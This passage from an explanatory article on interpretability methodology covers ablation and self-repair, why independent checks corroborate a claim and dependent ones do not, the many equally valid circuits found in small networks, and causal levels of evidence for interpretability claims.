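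Here $h_q$ is the activation at the position that attends, $h_k$ is the activation at the position it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The method repairs the attention link, but it uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so its estimates through MLP blocks are no longer linear and the MLP link becomes less reliable. Some newer tools still freeze attention, including *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building attribution graphs, which lists a fix as future work.

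### Parts that compensate

The last step, ablation, can lead researchers to reject a correct explanation if other parts of the network compensate for the ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases where ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B and found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers.

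Kamath and colleagues saw what looked like the same effect when Haiku completed "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt. To prevent this completion, they had to alter the inputs to roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. Freezing attention therefore also has a benefit, since it prevents some of this compensation, and it is worth running an ablation both with and without it.

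### What a second passed check is worth

Two methods corroborate each other only if one can fail when the other passes. Suppose 1,000 interpretability claims have prior odds of 1 to 4, so 200 are true and 800 are false. Each check passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

| Claims remaining | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
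| After passing one check | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| After passing a second, independent check | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| After passing a second, fully dependent check | 180 | 240 | 43% |

Independent here means that, within both the false claims and the true claims, passing the first check doesn't make a claim more likely to pass the second. The fully dependent check passes exactly the claims the first one passed, so it adds nothing. Real cases usually lie in between. If the second check passes 60% of the false claims that got through the first, and 90% of the true ones, the share of true claims rises to 53%.

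A failed check can be even more informative. If a claim passes the first check and fails an independent second one, its probability falls from 43% to about 10%. A fully dependent second check could not produce this drop.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects, and the result also held for reworded and new questions.

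All of these checks shared a weakness because they set neurons to zero. When Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions instead, the answer barely changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed. There was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

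Dependence can enter a chain in several ways:

- A probe, a steering vector and a circuit may all come from the same contrasting texts. If toxicity always comes with swear words in those texts, all three may track swear words.
- Linear probes, difference-in-means vectors and SAEs all represent concepts as directions. If a model encodes a concept nonlinearly, they can all miss it.
- Two analyses may use the same dictionary. If it lacks a feature, both a graph and an ablation of the graph's features will leave it out.

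Using new texts or a different kind of intervention therefore often adds more than using another named method. Disagreements also need careful interpretation because two methods may measure different things, as SAE features and the logit lens did when they gave different readings of Gemma's trained introspection vector.

### Many explanations for one network

Many explanations may pass even a correct causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute simple logical functions, so they could search exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and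 found 159 perfect matches to groups of neurons, with both algorithms reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that a more demanding task rules out more of them. Even so, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

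XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can fit unusually easily. But there is also evidence from language models. In a second experiment, Yavuz looked for groups of 12 neurons that could change the answer to a two-step question, for instance from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful, because a large network has so many subsets of connections that some produce nearly the same output.

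Circuits that look different don't always describe different mechanisms, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a sequence-copying task, varying how common the words were and repeating each extraction. The circuits contained different connections, but in all except the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance, so the differences were probably side effects of the search.

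So when methods are chained, a second test can rule out some of the remaining explanations only if they predict different results. Another faithfulness score on the same inputs would not rule out any of the 85 XOR circuits.

### Which claims can the evidence support?

Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference should decide which interpretability claims we expect to generalise. They distinguish three levels of claim, using refusal as an example. An association means that refusal is predictable from a layer's activations. An intervention shows that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that had just jailbroken it.

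Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. Probe accuracy measures an association, and so does how well a feature description predicts when the feature fires, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the model uses the concept. An ablation gives evidence that a component has an effect, but not that it is the only component that could produce that effect. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. Language models did the annotation, so this is a rough estimate.

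They also set out conditions under which a method would recover the right concepts, chiefly that each concept varies separately in the data, so researchers know what to check before relying on a result elsewhere. It's less clear how often the activations of large models meet these conditions, so for now the framework is more useful for identifying unsupported claims than for certifying sound ones.

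Combining methods is still worthwhile when each provides what the other lacks. A causal test can refute a probe's reading, for example when removing a direction leaves the behaviour unchanged even though a newly trained probe can no longer find the concept. A causal test can also correct another causal test, as when an ablation showed that Llama-3.1-8B's supposed carry subspace was probably a parasite feature.

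A concept can in turn make a circuit testable. In Haiku's question about the war, a list of attention heads would show only that the model attends to option B. Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features on 1945 helped to attract that attention. This label implies that moving the features to another option should change the answer, which the list of heads alone doesn't imply. They weakened the features on 1945 and added them to a wrong option, and the results supported the prediction. If Haiku had kept answering "B", that would have been evidence against the label, even if the label accurately described the texts that activate the features.
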